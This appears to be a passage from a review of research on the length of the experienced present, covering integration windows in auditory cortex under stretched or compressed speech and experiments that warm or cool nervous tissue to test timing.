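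White found only a few experiments that directly tested integration over seconds. In Burr and Santoro (2001), people watched dots moving together, hidden among random ones, and became better at detecting the common motion as the display lengthened to 2 or 3 seconds. This is a real integration window of about the length Pöppel proposes, but the brain may just be accumulating evidence until it can distinguish the motion from the noise. It would not need to do this for a clearly visible moving object.

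In *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014) cut silent film clips into segments of different lengths and scrambled the order of events within each segment. If the brain combines everything within a window, viewers should cope with scrambling inside that window and struggle when the scrambling extends beyond it. Viewers' ratings of difficulty rose sharply when the segments grew from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, and a second experiment placed the change between 2 and 3.2 seconds. White calls the result suggestive but wants it repeated with other senses and materials. The ratings also measure how easily people follow a story, which they could do by remembering one shot while watching the next.

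### Three claps

Dainton objects that none of Pöppel's evidence directly concerns the experience of change, and proposes a test in which a person claps three times, leaving a second between claps. If the specious present lasted three seconds, the first clap could still be part of it when the third sounds two seconds later. Dainton expects that people will no longer be directly aware of the first clap by then, although they will easily remember it.

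A supporter of Pöppel could reply that the windows follow one another in steps, so the first and third claps may fall into different ones. If the windows last three seconds and start independently of the claps, a boundary will separate the first clap from the third two-thirds of the time. In the remaining third of attempts, all three claps should fall within one present. Someone who repeats the test and never experiences all three claps as present together has some evidence against such a window.

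The test requires people to distinguish a sound they are still aware of from one they vividly remember. This is easier at two seconds than at half a second, so the test is more useful for ruling out a long present than for measuring a short one. A retentional theorist might also say that the first clap remains in experience as something just past, although most people probably wouldn't describe a two-second-old clap that way.

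### White's alternatives

White concludes that there is no general three-second present. Two of the phenomena he reviewed have fairly consistent durations, but the limit on grouping beats is about 1.5 seconds, while each view of the Necker cube lasts about 5 seconds before it switches.

He instead proposes an "envelope of integration", in which many processes combine information over different lengths of time. Someone listening to a story combines sounds into words over about 0.7 seconds, words into sentences over several seconds, and sentences into larger passages over half a minute or more. Further processing combines the results into an impression of what is going on. Each process is limited by the amount of information it can handle, so the envelope has no fixed length. The envelope's contents change piece by piece, as in his account of shorter windows. If the brain instead replaced everything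 every three seconds, two sounds a few milliseconds apart could end up in separate units, and the listener would lose the start of the sentence.

White admits that little is known about how the separate results are combined, and his review sets consciousness aside. The review is strong evidence against a single three-second mechanism, but it does not establish how much of the envelope a person experiences as present.

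His later work deals with shorter times. In 2020 he proposed that the brain first holds the results of perception in a "perceived present" for no more than about a tenth of a second. In *The perceptual timescape*, White (2024) adds a second store that lasts up to about a second, though most of its contents disappear after about 300 milliseconds. Psychologists have long known of a brief store like this, but usually pictured it as a fading image. The psychologist Ralph Haber objected in 1983 that such an image would smear anything that moved. White answers that the store labels each item with how long ago it occurred and what it came before or after. It can then represent a ball as having been on the left and now being on the right, without blurring the two positions.

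This store holds more than working memory does. In one set of experiments, it held about six detailed objects, while visual working memory held one in detail and another roughly. People cannot maintain its contents by rehearsing them, as they can with a telephone number. Its duration is similar to the shorter estimates of the specious present, and its labels resemble those a retentional theorist would look for, but a cinematic theorist could equally treat the store as a very short memory. White deliberately takes no position on whether its contents are conscious.

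### Perceiving change and keeping track of it

Much of the disagreement about the length of the present comes from measuring two different spans. One is the time within which a person directly perceives change, such as the movement of a waving hand. The other is the longer time that working memory holds together, so that a listener at the end of a musical phrase still knows how it began. James himself insisted that recalling an event after it has left the specious present is entirely different from perceiving it as just past. But the beat-counting experiments behind his estimate of a dozen seconds could not separate the two.

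Memory could also explain some of the better evidence for Pöppel's figure. When people cannot rehearse what they have just learned, about half of the forgetting happens in the first three seconds. In 2012, Roll and colleagues presented written sentences so that three clauses took 2.7, 4.0 or 8.1 seconds. Brain recordings suggested that readers inserted a boundary between phrases about every 2.7 seconds, regardless of the pace. White accepts this as evidence of a limit measured in seconds, but attributes it to the fading of verbal memory. The experiment changed only the speed of the stimulus, as did those with faster streams of lines, so the result does not count against the relative-timescale view.

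Pöppel's window still has supporters. *Sub- and Supra-Second Timing in Auditory Perception* (2022) relies on much the same findings, and *Time consciousness* (2021) argues that they point to a similar range even if separate mechanisms produce them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats such agreement between findings as one piece of evidence for a common mechanism, but notes that the idea's usefulness also depends on connecting it with research on temporal experience. The clap test suggests this connection is weak, at least if the experienced present is the span in which people perceive change directly.

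For the shorter span, estimates of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds are more plausible than 3 seconds, although they rest on introspection and a few old experiments. The longer span has no definite limit, because people can keep information in working memory by rehearsing it. Both are estimates of the most that a person can take in or hold together, so neither can establish that experience needs a minimum amount of clock time.

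## Experiments that stretch or compress what is heard

Listeners can still understand a word spoken in half the usual time. Some part of the listener's brain might combine sound over a window of 200 milliseconds when speech is at normal speed. A time-yoked window keeps its length in milliseconds when sound is stretched or compressed, so it would take in twice as much of the faster word. A structure-yoked window stretches or shrinks with the sound, so it would shorten to 100 milliseconds and take in the same part of the word as before.

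The difference matters for speech because its units vary so much in length. *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time* (Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a large collection of recordings, the longer examples of a typical phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as "s" or "a") lasted about six times as long as the shorter ones. Researchers have usually modeled hearing with time-yoked windows, but they have often modeled language as if the brain combines phonemes or words, however long each one takes.

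### Measuring a window by changing what surrounds a sound

Norman-Haignere and colleagues define an integration window as the stretch of time within which a sound can alter a neural response. They measure it with a method called temporal context invariance, which doesn't require knowing which features of the sound a group of neurons responds to.

The experimenters cut a recording into segments of equal length and play each segment in at least two contexts. For example, they might play a segment within its original sentence and also between segments taken at random from elsewhere. They then compare the neural responses to that segment across contexts, moment by moment.

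Suppose the neurons near an electrode have a window of 100 milliseconds. When a segment begins, their window still contains mostly the preceding sound, which differs between the contexts, so the two responses are unrelated. As the segment continues, it fills more of the window and the responses become more alike. A 37-millisecond segment never fills the window, so the surrounding sound always affects the response. If the segment lasts 111 milliseconds, it briefly fills the whole window, and at that point the context no longer matters. The shortest segment that fills the window in this way gives the window's length.

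To compare the responses, the experimenters correlate those from the two contexts across all the segments, separately for each moment, such as 50 milliseconds after a segment starts. With perfect recordings, the correlation would rise from 0 and reach 1 once the segment filled the window. Real recordings are noisy, so the experimenters also repeat whole sequences unchanged to find the highest correlation they could expect. They then fit a smooth window to the results from every segment length and every moment.

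### Fast and slow speech in human auditory cortex

The recordings came from 15 people with epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures, and these measure activity far more precisely than electrodes on the scalp. The patients heard parts of a spoken story in segments of 37, 111, 333, 1,000 and 3,000 milliseconds. Norman-Haignere and colleagues compressed one version of the story by a factor of √3 (about 1.7) and stretched another by the same factor, without changing the pitch. Each word therefore lasted three times as long in the slow version as in the fast one, but people can still understand speech at both speeds.

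The windows were longer in areas farther from the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex. The median was 80 milliseconds in the nearest areas, 130 in the next and 272 in the farthest. If the windows were structure-yoked, they should also have been three times as long for the slow speech as for the fast. Norman-Haignere and colleagues measured how far they followed the speech with an index:

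yoking index = (log w_slow − log w_fast) / log 3

Here w_slow and w_fast are the window lengths for slow and fast speech. The index is 0 if the window keeps its length and 1 if it triples. The median across 110 electrodes was 0.04. At that value, a window that lasted 100 milliseconds for the fast speech would last about 104 milliseconds for the slow speech, rather than the 300 it would last if it stretched as much as the words. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between patients, the estimated average increase was 7 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 12 per cent.

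Norman-Haignere and colleagues had expected that windows might become structure-yoked farther from the primary auditory cortex, in areas that respond specifically to speech. But the index did not rise with distance or with the length of the window, so the auditory cortex takes in less of a sentence at once when the speech is slow. If phonemes lasted 80 milliseconds at the original speed, a 272-millisecond window would cover about six of them in the fast version and two in the slow one. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that people can still recognise slow speech because the longer windows cover enough of it, or because areas beyond the auditory cortex adjust to its speed.

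These figures come from a preprint. The team's earlier conference paper, *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex* (2024), gave almost the same result for 16 patients. *Nature Neuroscience* published the full study in 2025. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Speeding Up Speech Doesn’t Speed Up Brain Processing*, still describes the lengthening as very small, about 5 per cent relative to the change in the speech.

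Stretching a recording evenly is somewhat unnatural, because people do not shorten every sound equally when they talk faster. Norman-Haignere (2025) reports in a Bluesky thread that the team replicated the result with naturally fast and slow speech.

### A network whose windows follow the words

A method that could not detect structure-yoked windows would also give an index near 0, so Norman-Haignere and colleagues tested theirs on computer models whose windows they knew. The index was near 0 for a model that combined sound energy over a fixed time, and near 1 for a model that combined phonemes over a window that stretched with the speech.

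They also tested DeepSpeech2, an eight-layer neural network trained to turn speech into text. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021) had already shown that the method works on such networks. DeepSpeech2's early layers had short, time-yoked windows. In later layers, the windows became longer and increasingly stretched and shrank with the speech. An untrained copy of the network showed no such change. Because the network was trained only on natural speech, it must have learned to adjust its windows from the ordinary variation in how long sounds last.

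This shows that the method can find structure-yoked windows in a complicated system, and that a system can stretch its windows without changing its own speed. The network processed sound in steps of the same length whether the speech was fast or slow, but its later layers learned to combine more steps when the speech was slow.

The auditory cortex evidently does not do the same, although the comparison is not quite fair. The network could use later sounds in the recording to interpret earlier ones, whereas a listener's brain has to respond as the sound arrives.

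### Smaller groups of neurons in ferrets

Each electrode in the patients' brains picked up the combined activity of thousands of neurons. To measure activity on a smaller scale, Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025) used the same method with much finer electrodes in awake ferrets. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* reports windows from about 15 to 150 milliseconds, with a median of 31 milliseconds in the primary auditory cortex and 54 milliseconds outside it. Windows were longer outside the primary cortex whether the animals heard speech, music or ferret calls.

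In a separate experiment, Sabat and colleagues stretched and compressed speech and ferret calls by a factor of 2. They recorded 117 "multi-units", each combining signals from a few neurons near the tip of an electrode, rather than isolating single neurons as in other parts of the study. The electrodes were outside the primary cortex, where they thought structure-yoked windows were most likely.

On average, windows were about 12 per cent longer for stretched sounds than for sounds at their natural speed, and about 8 per cent longer for compressed sounds. Windows yoked to the structure of sounds should have become shorter when the sounds were compressed. The overall effect of speed fell just short of statistical significance. Sabat and colleagues describe the difference in speed between the stretched and compressed sounds as twofold in some places and fourfold in others, but the difference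 of about 4 per cent between their windows is tiny compared with either figure.

An average could hide a minority of units that did adjust. To check, Sabat and colleagues split each unit's data in two and analysed the halves separately. The length of a unit's window had a correlation of 0.72 between the halves, but the degree to which the window followed the speed of the sound had a correlation of only 0.09. The apparent differences between units in how far they adjusted were therefore mostly noise.

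The ferrets only listened, so Sabat and colleagues did not test whether attention or a task could change the windows. The recordings covered only the auditory cortex.

### Brain responses that scale with a story

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2014) played a seven-minute story to people during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen. The story lasted 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 per cent of its original time, with data from 15 people for each version.

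Lerner and colleagues then stretched or compressed the recorded brain responses to see whether they matched the responses to the original story. The rescaled responses to the 75, 150 and 200 per cent versions matched about as well as two groups' responses to the original matched each other. The match was worse for the double-speed version, which was also hard to understand. In a separate test, listeners grasped the gist of 65 per cent of its sentences, compared with 94 per cent at the original speed.

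The scaling occurred even in the temporo-parietal junction, an area toward the back of the brain that seems to combine information over about 30 seconds. Lerner and colleagues had found this long window in earlier work by scrambling the order of words, sentences or paragraphs. The area responded consistently only if whole paragraphs stayed intact. From the scaling, they concluded that the brain combines information over "a relative timescale" and that a window's length should be measured in units of information.

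### A response can stretch while its window stays fixed

A neural response can get longer while the window that produces it stays the same length. For example, a neuron whose activity reflects the average loudness of the last 100 milliseconds would respond for 3.1 seconds to a loud passage that lasts 3 seconds, and for 6.1 seconds to one that lasts 6 seconds.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues found in their own recordings that responses can stretch with speech even when integration windows hardly change. They stretched the response to the fast speech threefold and compared it with the response to the slow speech. After allowing for noise, the correlations were 0.47, 0.43 and 0.39 in the three groups of areas. In DeepSpeech2, responses stretched with the speech about as much in the time-yoked early layers as in later ones, and training made little difference. Stretched responses are therefore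 poor evidence for structure-yoked windows.

This explains Lerner's results in the early auditory areas, where windows are short compared with words and sentences. It is less convincing for an area with a 30-second window. If that window kept its length, it would cover only half as much of a story that took twice as long, so the response should not simply be a slower version of the original.

But the fMRI results may not be precise enough to distinguish a window that scales with the story from one of fixed length. In the temporo-parietal junction, the correlations with the original response were only 0.23 to 0.32, so a moderate change in the response could have gone unnoticed. Lerner and colleagues used a simulation to check that fMRI could detect responses that scaled perfectly with the story, but they did not simulate the responses that a fixed 30-second window would produce.

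The findings of both studies could also be correct, but for different parts of the brain. Norman-Haignere and colleagues studied windows shorter than a second in the auditory cortex, and had too few long segments to measure windows of several seconds elsewhere. Windows might be time-yoked in the auditory cortex and structure-yoked in areas that follow the meaning of a story. Researchers could test this by recording from inside those areas and using Norman-Haignere and colleagues' method, but each patient would have to listen for much longer.

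### Where fast speech becomes hard to follow

If later areas adjust to the speed of speech, they do so only up to a point. In 2012, Vagharchakian and colleagues reported that the higher language areas did not speed up their processing when sentences were faster. Lerner and colleagues, whose results differed, suggest this may be because the 2012 study used separate sentences of about 2.8 seconds, which engage these areas less than a continuous story does. Hertrich, Dietrich and Ackermann (2013), in *How can audiovisual pathways enhance the temporal resolution of time-compressed speech*, interpret the 2012 study as evidence for a limit on how much speech the brain can store briefly, because the auditory cortex can follow speech at a wide range of speeds.

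An experiment by Ghitza and Greenberg (2009), which Lerner and colleagues cite, also places the limit after the earliest stages of hearing. Speech at three times its normal speed is hard to understand, but people understand it much better when about 80 milliseconds of silence are inserted after every 40 milliseconds of speech. The fragments are still as fast as before, so early auditory areas must be able to process them.

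Each fragment and its silence together last 120 milliseconds, as long as the fragment took before the experimenters sped it up. The silences restore the original rate at which new speech arrives. Some later process apparently needs a certain number of milliseconds for each piece of speech, at least in a brain running at its ordinary speed.

### Counting tones instead of milliseconds

There is more direct evidence that some brain activity covers a fixed number of sounds. Baumgarten, Maniscalco and colleagues (2021), in *Neural integration underlying naturalistic prediction flexibly adapts to varying sensory input rate*, played sequences of 34 tones to 20 people and recorded their brains' magnetic fields. Each tone lasted 150, 300 or 600 milliseconds, depending on the sequence. The pitch rose and fell in a partly predictable way, and people rated how well the last tone fitted the rest. Their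 ratings showed that they could partly predict its pitch at all three speeds.

The second-to-last tone always had the same pitch, but the earlier tones implied different pitches for the last one. Differences in brain activity during the second-to-last tone could therefore reveal the brain's prediction. Baumgarten and colleagues calculated how many earlier tones helped explain the activity at each sensor. If the brain combined tones over a fixed duration, it should have used four times as many at the fastest speed as at the slowest.

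The activity related to prediction reflected about seven tones at every speed, which last about 1 second at the fastest speed, 2 seconds at the middle speed and 4 seconds at the slowest. This window is structure-yoked and much longer than those in the auditory cortex.

Baumgarten and colleagues also found a group of sensors over the front of the head that they interpret as combining tones over a fixed time, but the evidence for this is weaker. They plotted the number of tones used at the three speeds as a point in three-dimensional space, and measured its angle from two lines, one representing a fixed number of tones and the other a fixed time. The lines are about 28 degrees apart, and the frontal sensors were about 22 degrees from the fixed-time line. This was closer than expected by chance, but the sensors' windows were far from constant in length.

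The method also differs from that of Norman-Haignere and colleagues. It estimates how many past tones are related to brain activity at one moment, but a brain that remembers seven tones could produce that relation without processing them all in one window. The method does not show that all seven tones still seem present to the listener, either.

### What "absolute time" means in these studies

Norman-Haignere and colleagues describe windows in the auditory cortex as yoked to "absolute time". The Zuckerman Institute's *Millisecond Windows of Time May Be Key to How We Hear* likewise says that the basic unit of processing is "physical time". As in the experiments with streams of lines, these phrases mean only that the windows did not follow the speed of the stimulus, so they do not support the absolute-timescale view. Nima Mesgarani, a senior researcher on the study, is more exact in the same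 article when he says that the auditory cortex has a "fixed, internal timescale".

An internal timescale can depend on how fast the tissue works. Norman-Haignere and colleagues think the windows may partly reflect the way neurons connect and feed signals back to one another, which would determine how quickly a circuit gathers and loses information. The rescaling argument from the start of the report implies that if all those processes ran three times faster, a 272-millisecond window would shrink to about 91 milliseconds. Changing the speech cannot test this, because the patients' brains ran at their usual speed throughout. Experiments that warm or cool nervous tissue come closer to testing it.

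Lerner's "relative timescale" is equally easy to confuse with the relative-timescale view of consciousness. If every window in the auditory cortex had tripled in length along with the speech, that would have shown only that the brain adjusts to its input, as the later layers of DeepSpeech2 do. Supporters of either view about consciousness can accept that windows are time-yoked in one area and structure-yoked in another.

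The recordings support the more modest claim that some human integration windows have stable lengths in milliseconds. In the auditory cortex, a window's length hardly changes when speech slows down threefold. But the lengths vary from place to place, from about 50 to 400 milliseconds in human recordings, so they don't give a single figure for the length of a moment.

These windows also don't measure conscious experience. The method compares electrical responses and doesn't depend on what the patients report hearing. Earlier sounds can affect the auditory cortex even in unconscious animals. *Stream segregation in the anesthetized auditory cortex* describes neurons whose responses to repeated tones changed over as long as 2 seconds under anaesthesia. An 80-millisecond window in the auditory cortex could therefore belong to processing that never becomes conscious, or to an early stage of a percept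 that takes much longer to form.

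## Experiments that warm or cool the nervous system

Experimenters can test whether an integration window depends on the speed of nervous tissue by warming or cooling the tissue, which changes its speed a little. Neurons rely on chemical reactions and on proteins that open and close to let ions through, and most of these processes slow down in the cold.

### How much heat speeds up a brain

Biologists usually describe the effect of temperature with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when its temperature rises by 10 °C. For a change of ΔT degrees,

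speed-up = Q10^(ΔT/10)

If a process has a Q10 of 2.5, a fever that raises body temperature by 2 °C speeds it up by a factor of 2.5^0.2, or about 1.2. Someone trying to count to 60 at one number per second would then finish in about 50 seconds.

A review, *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties*, puts the brain's average Q10 at about 2.3, but individual processes differ. In a 2 °C fever, a process with a Q10 of 1.3 would speed up by 5 per cent and one with a Q10 of 3 by 25 per cent. Most of the brain's processes would run faster, but not all by the same amount.

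A fever also doesn't change the speed of events outside the body, so even a brain that ran uniformly 1.2 times faster would respond to a minute of music as if it had been slowed to last 72 seconds.

### Counting seconds with a fever

In the early 1930s, the American physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his wife, who had influenza, thought time was passing very slowly. Wearden's *Origins and development of internal clock theories of time* describes how Hoagland repeatedly asked her to count to 60 at one number per second. The higher her temperature, the faster she counted, except at the very highest, perhaps because the illness had weakened her. In 1927, the French psychologist François had found that people's time judgements changed when he warmed their bodies with a high-frequency electric current.

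Mrs Hoagland's counting is evidence about judged duration. Her remark that time passed slowly may concern felt duration, but illness and boredom could also explain it.

Later experimenters used heated rooms, heated helmets, and hot and cold baths. Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995), in *Feeling the heat*, reviewed the experiments published from 1927 to 1993 and put their results on a common scale. Subjective time ran faster in almost all the experiments that raised body temperature and slower in the few that lowered it. Higher temperatures generally had larger effects.

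This pattern held only when people knew in advance that they would have to judge time, and body temperature had no effect on estimates they were unexpectedly asked to give afterward. If heat sped up everything in the brain, we might expect those estimates to grow too, because more would have gone through the person's mind. Heat may instead affect something more specific, such as the pace at which people count.

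Wearden and Penton-Voak thought the most likely explanation was arousal, since being overheated is stressful and a tense person may count faster. Baddeley's tests of 20 divers before and after they got cold provide some evidence against this. *Frequency matters* (Hines, Poulter and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16 of the divers tended to count faster when they were warmer, but only 12 did so when their hearts beat faster. But heart rate is only one sign of arousal.

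### One chemical clock or several processes

Hoagland proposed that a single chemical reaction supplied the ticks of an internal clock. Chemists describe how the rate of a reaction depends on temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

rate = A · e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero, R is a constant, and A and E depend on the reaction. E, the activation energy, determines how strongly the reaction's rate depends on temperature. On a graph of the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, the equation gives a straight line with a slope of −E/R. Hoagland calculated E from his own data and from François's and got similar values, which he took as evidence that a single reaction was involved. In 1966, Bell obtained different values and suggested that more than one process was involved.

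If everyone's clock uses the same reaction, everyone's line should have the same slope. Hancock (1984), in *An Endogenous Metric for the Control of Perception of Brief Temporal Intervals*, argued that earlier results failed this test. The general trend appeared in people's combined data, but individuals were inconsistent.

Hancock (1993), in *Body temperature influences on time perception*, warmed people's heads and measured the temperature deep in the ear canal. The intervals they produced got shorter as the temperature rose, but not along the smooth curve that a single chemical reaction would give. Hancock inferred that time perception is stable over a certain range of temperatures and depends on temperature only outside it.

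Hines and colleagues give average results from this experiment and from Baddeley's divers. One can calculate Q10 from the speed-up, which is the time people took when cooler divided by the time they took when warmer.

| Task | Difference in temperature | Time taken when cooler | Time taken when warmer | Implied Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce 1 second (Hancock) | 0.8 °C | 1.056 s | 0.981 s | 2.5 |
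| Produce 41 seconds (Hancock) | 0.8 °C | 46.0 s | 40.0 s | 5.7 |
| Count to 60 (Baddeley) | 1.3 °C | About 70 s | About 64 s | 2.0 |

Two of these values are close to the brain's average Q10. But with the same rise in temperature, Hancock's volunteers sped up by about 8 per cent on the short interval and 15 per cent on the long one. A single clock should have sped up by the same proportion on both.

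Natural changes in body temperature give even higher values. The German biologist Jürgen Aschoff kept people in an underground isolation unit for several days. A person who was a few tenths of a degree warmer might produce a 10-second interval one second faster. Even if the difference was half a degree, this implies a Q10 of about 8, which is much too high for most reactions in the brain. Alertness also varies with body temperature over the day, so it may account for part of the effect.

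### Timing and decisions in a hot tub

Heat should also speed up perception and decisions if it speeds up the whole brain. Van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, tested 27 men in water at 36 °C on one day and 38 °C on another. Only the warmer water was meant to raise their core temperature. The men had learned to produce a one-second interval with two button presses. In the warmer water, their intervals had become shorter by the end of the session, which lasted up to an hour. This timing suggests that the rise in body temperature caused the change, not just the feel of hot water.

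The men also had to choose, within a second, which of two circles flickered more often. In the warmer water, they answered faster but seemed to make more mistakes. Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which the brain gathers evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. A uniformly faster brain would gather evidence faster, but they found no systematic sign of this. Instead, the threshold fell, so the men decided on less evidence. In the warmer water, the men whose one-second intervals shrank the most even tended to gather evidence more slowly.

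The men may have answered early because the deadline seemed closer. Discomfort could also have made them hasty or distracted. *The Clamping of End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Does Not Influence Cognitive Function Performance* reports another experiment, in which overheated people reacted faster without becoming less accurate, so the effect on decisions probably depends on the task. The hot-tub results give little reason to think that warming a person speeds them up and changes nothing else.

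### Slowing a bird's song

Experimenters can target particular brain regions more precisely in animals. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, studied zebra finches, which repeat a learned song phrase lasting 0.5 to 1 second. Each phrase consists of syllables about 100 milliseconds long, and the sound within a syllable can change over 10 milliseconds. The birds' timing varies by only about 1 per cent from one performance to the next.

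In the songbird brain, a region called HVC sends signals to another called RA, which acts through further neurons to control the muscles used for singing. Long and Fee placed a small electric cooling device over HVC on both sides of the brain. All ten birds sang more slowly, and their phrases lengthened by 16.9 to 44.9 per cent. The sounds themselves hardly changed. MIT News compares this to turning the drum of a music box more slowly.

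The song stretched by similar proportions at every level. For each degree of cooling, the details within syllables lengthened by 2.9 per cent, the intervals between the starts of syllables by 3.1 per cent and the intervals between the starts of phrases by 3.2 per cent. The silent gaps between syllables stretched slightly more, by 3.7 per cent.

Cooling RA by as much as 10 °C had no detectable effect on timing, once Long and Fee had allowed for the slight cooling it caused in HVC. But it did slow the steady background firing of RA's neurons, which in anaesthetised birds fell to about two-fifths of its usual rate, as expected for a process with a Q10 of 2.5. So slowing a region's neurons changes the timing of behaviour only if that region helps to set the timing.

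Long and Fee explain this with a chain of neurons in HVC that activate one another in sequence. Each neuron that signals to RA fires a single burst of about 6 milliseconds at a particular point in the song. If cooling makes each step take slightly longer, the delays add up and the whole song stretches. RA responds to the signals as they arrive, so a small extra delay in RA would shift the song without stretching it.

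The stretching was still much weaker than expected if everything that sets the song's speed had cooled. At 2.83 per cent per degree, 6.5 °C of cooling lengthens a phrase by about 18 per cent, which implies a Q10 of only about 1.3. A Q10 of 2.5 would have lengthened it by 81 per cent. Later work suggests that the timing also depends on a larger loop through other brain regions, which would have stayed warm.

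### When slowing one part breaks the pattern

Cooling one region too far can change a pattern instead of stretching it. Goldin, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, cooled HVC in seven canaries. All seven sang more slowly at first. In the four birds cooled by more than about 5 °C, some syllables broke into shorter ones. The normal syllables returned when HVC warmed up.

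Goldin and colleagues had predicted the breaks with a model in which HVC sends a regular signal to the circuits that control breathing. These circuits have their own rhythm and may produce one pulse of breath for every two cycles of the signal. In one simulation, a signal of 20 cycles a second produced 10 pulses a second. When the signal slowed to 14 cycles a second, the circuits switched to one pulse per cycle, and the pulses sped up to 14 a second.

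If the breathing circuits had slowed in the same proportion as HVC, the pattern would only have stretched. Speeding up or slowing down only part of the system can therefore have effects that a uniform change would not. If cooling or heating part of a person's brain altered their experience, the cause might be a mismatch between the speeds of its parts rather than their absolute speed.

### Cooling and warming the rat striatum

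In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether the speed of brain activity affects time judgements. They studied the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. Earlier recordings had shown that activity there passes through a regular series of patterns while an animal judges an interval. The patterns advance faster when the animal goes on to judge the interval long.

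Monteiro and colleagues built a device that could cool the striatum by about 2.7 or 5.1 °C or warm it by about 1.5 °C. They first used it on four anaesthetised rats. Every 1.5 seconds, they used a brief burst of light pulses to stimulate neurons they had made light-sensitive in a region connected to the striatum. Each burst set off a pattern of activity in the striatum that lasted several hundred milliseconds. Cooling stretched the pattern and warming compressed it, but its general form stayed the same. A computer program that estimated elapsed time from this activity underestimated it when the tissue was cool and overestimated it when the tissue was warm.

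In the main experiment, other rats heard two tones separated by 0.6 to 2.4 seconds. They had learned to go to one side for a water reward if the interval was shorter than 1.5 seconds, and to the other side if it was longer. Some could move around during the interval, while others had to keep their noses in a central port.

When Monteiro and colleagues cooled the striatum, all 11 rats judged intervals to be short more often. Six rats had a newer version of the device that could also warm the striatum, and warming made them answer "long" more often. The shift was larger with stronger cooling, and was clearest for intervals near 1.5 seconds. These results would be expected if the rats judged time by neural activity that cooling slowed and warming sped up. For example, if the activity took 10 per cent longer than normal, it would need 1.65 seconds to reach the state it normally reaches after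 1.5 seconds, so an interval of 1.6 seconds would seem shorter than 1.5 seconds.

The rats' movements did not scale in the same way. On average, the rats moved slightly more slowly with both warming and cooling. If the striatum controlled each moment of a movement, warming should have sped them up. The background firing of striatal neurons in the anaesthetised rats also fell with both warming and cooling. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the overall level of activity affects how vigorously an animal moves, and that how fast its patterns change affects when the animal decides to act.

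Cooling the motor cortex, which lies above the striatum, had a much smaller effect on judgements, so the results are less likely to have come from cooling the tissue the probes passed through. One weakness is that Monteiro and colleagues did not record activity and judgements in the same animals while changing the temperature. The stretched patterns came from anaesthetised rats, whose brains may produce them differently.

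These results suggest that certain time judgements depend on the rate of a neural process rather than on a fixed number of milliseconds. The relative-timescale view predicts this, but the absolute-timescale view can too, since both allow judgements to follow neural activity. The rats' answers don't show how long the interval felt, or whether it felt like anything. The rest of the rat's brain also stayed at its usual temperature, so the experiment changed the speed of one process relative to the others. A change of 5 °C also alters neural speeds by far less than the thousandfold speed-up in the thought experiment.

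### How unevenly tissue responds to heat

Different processes in the brain respond differently to temperature even when the whole body is warmed, so the problem of mismatched parts remains. Saul, Hayat and Selhorst, in *Visual Evoked Potentials During Hyperthermia*, raised the temperature of ten healthy people by an average of 2.5 °C and measured the brain's electrical response to a pattern. One peak in this response, which normally occurs after about 100 milliseconds, came 6.1 milliseconds earlier, a change of about 6 per cent. With a Q10 of 2.3, it would have come about 19 milliseconds earlier.

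Temperature can affect one component of a brain rhythm more than another. The theta rhythm in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, speeds up when the rat runs faster. Early recordings found that theta's frequency also closely followed body temperature between 24 and 42 °C. But Hines and colleagues describe later evidence that, near normal body temperature, warmth mainly increases how much theta speeds up with running, and doesn't seem to change the part of its frequency that is independent of running speed.

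Temperature affects the strength of brain activity as well as its speed. In *Hyperthermia-Induced Changes in EEG of Anesthetized Mice Subjected to Passive Heat Exposure*, the alpha rhythm lost more than half its power when the mice warmed from 37 to 42 °C, and three other rhythms also weakened. *Brain Temperature Alters Contributions of Excitatory and Inhibitory Inputs* reports that responses in the rat frontal cortex came later as the tissue cooled. The responses also grew stronger as the temperature fell to about 17 °C, then weakened and almost disappeared below 10 °C.

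Even mild cooling impairs people's memory. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* cites evidence that people lose about 70 per cent of the information they would normally remember when their body temperature falls to 34 or 35 °C. With a Q10 of 2.3, cooling by 2.5 °C would slow the brain by less than a fifth. If everything slowed in proportion, people should still remember information presented at a slower pace. But the memory loss doesn't show that the steps in memory must happen within a certain number of milliseconds, because the cold may have weakened or unbalanced the processes involved.

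### Perceptual windows in a warmed brain

A better test of the windows in perception would change the temperature of the whole brain, and of the eyes and ears, by the same known amount. The experimenter would measure each person's order threshold at several temperatures while keeping them equally alert, and use brain recordings to check how much the tissue had sped up. If a rise of 2.5 °C made everything run 1.23 times faster, a threshold of 50 milliseconds should fall to about 41 milliseconds. The experimenter could then speed up the stimuli by the same factor. If warming had sped up the whole nervous system uniformly, people should perform as they did at normal temperature with the original stimuli.

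The closest experiment is Namerow's (1971) *Temperature Effect on Critical Flicker Fusion in Multiple Sclerosis*, which exposed ten healthy people to hot, moist air and found that their flicker-fusion frequency rose slightly. This would be expected if their visual systems had sped up, but the heat may also have made them more alert.

The same heat sharply lowered the flicker-fusion frequency in 18 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the insulation around nerve fibres. In one case it fell by 40 per cent when body temperature rose by only 0.2 °C. The two groups differed within two minutes, before core temperature had changed much, so brain warming may not have been the only cause.

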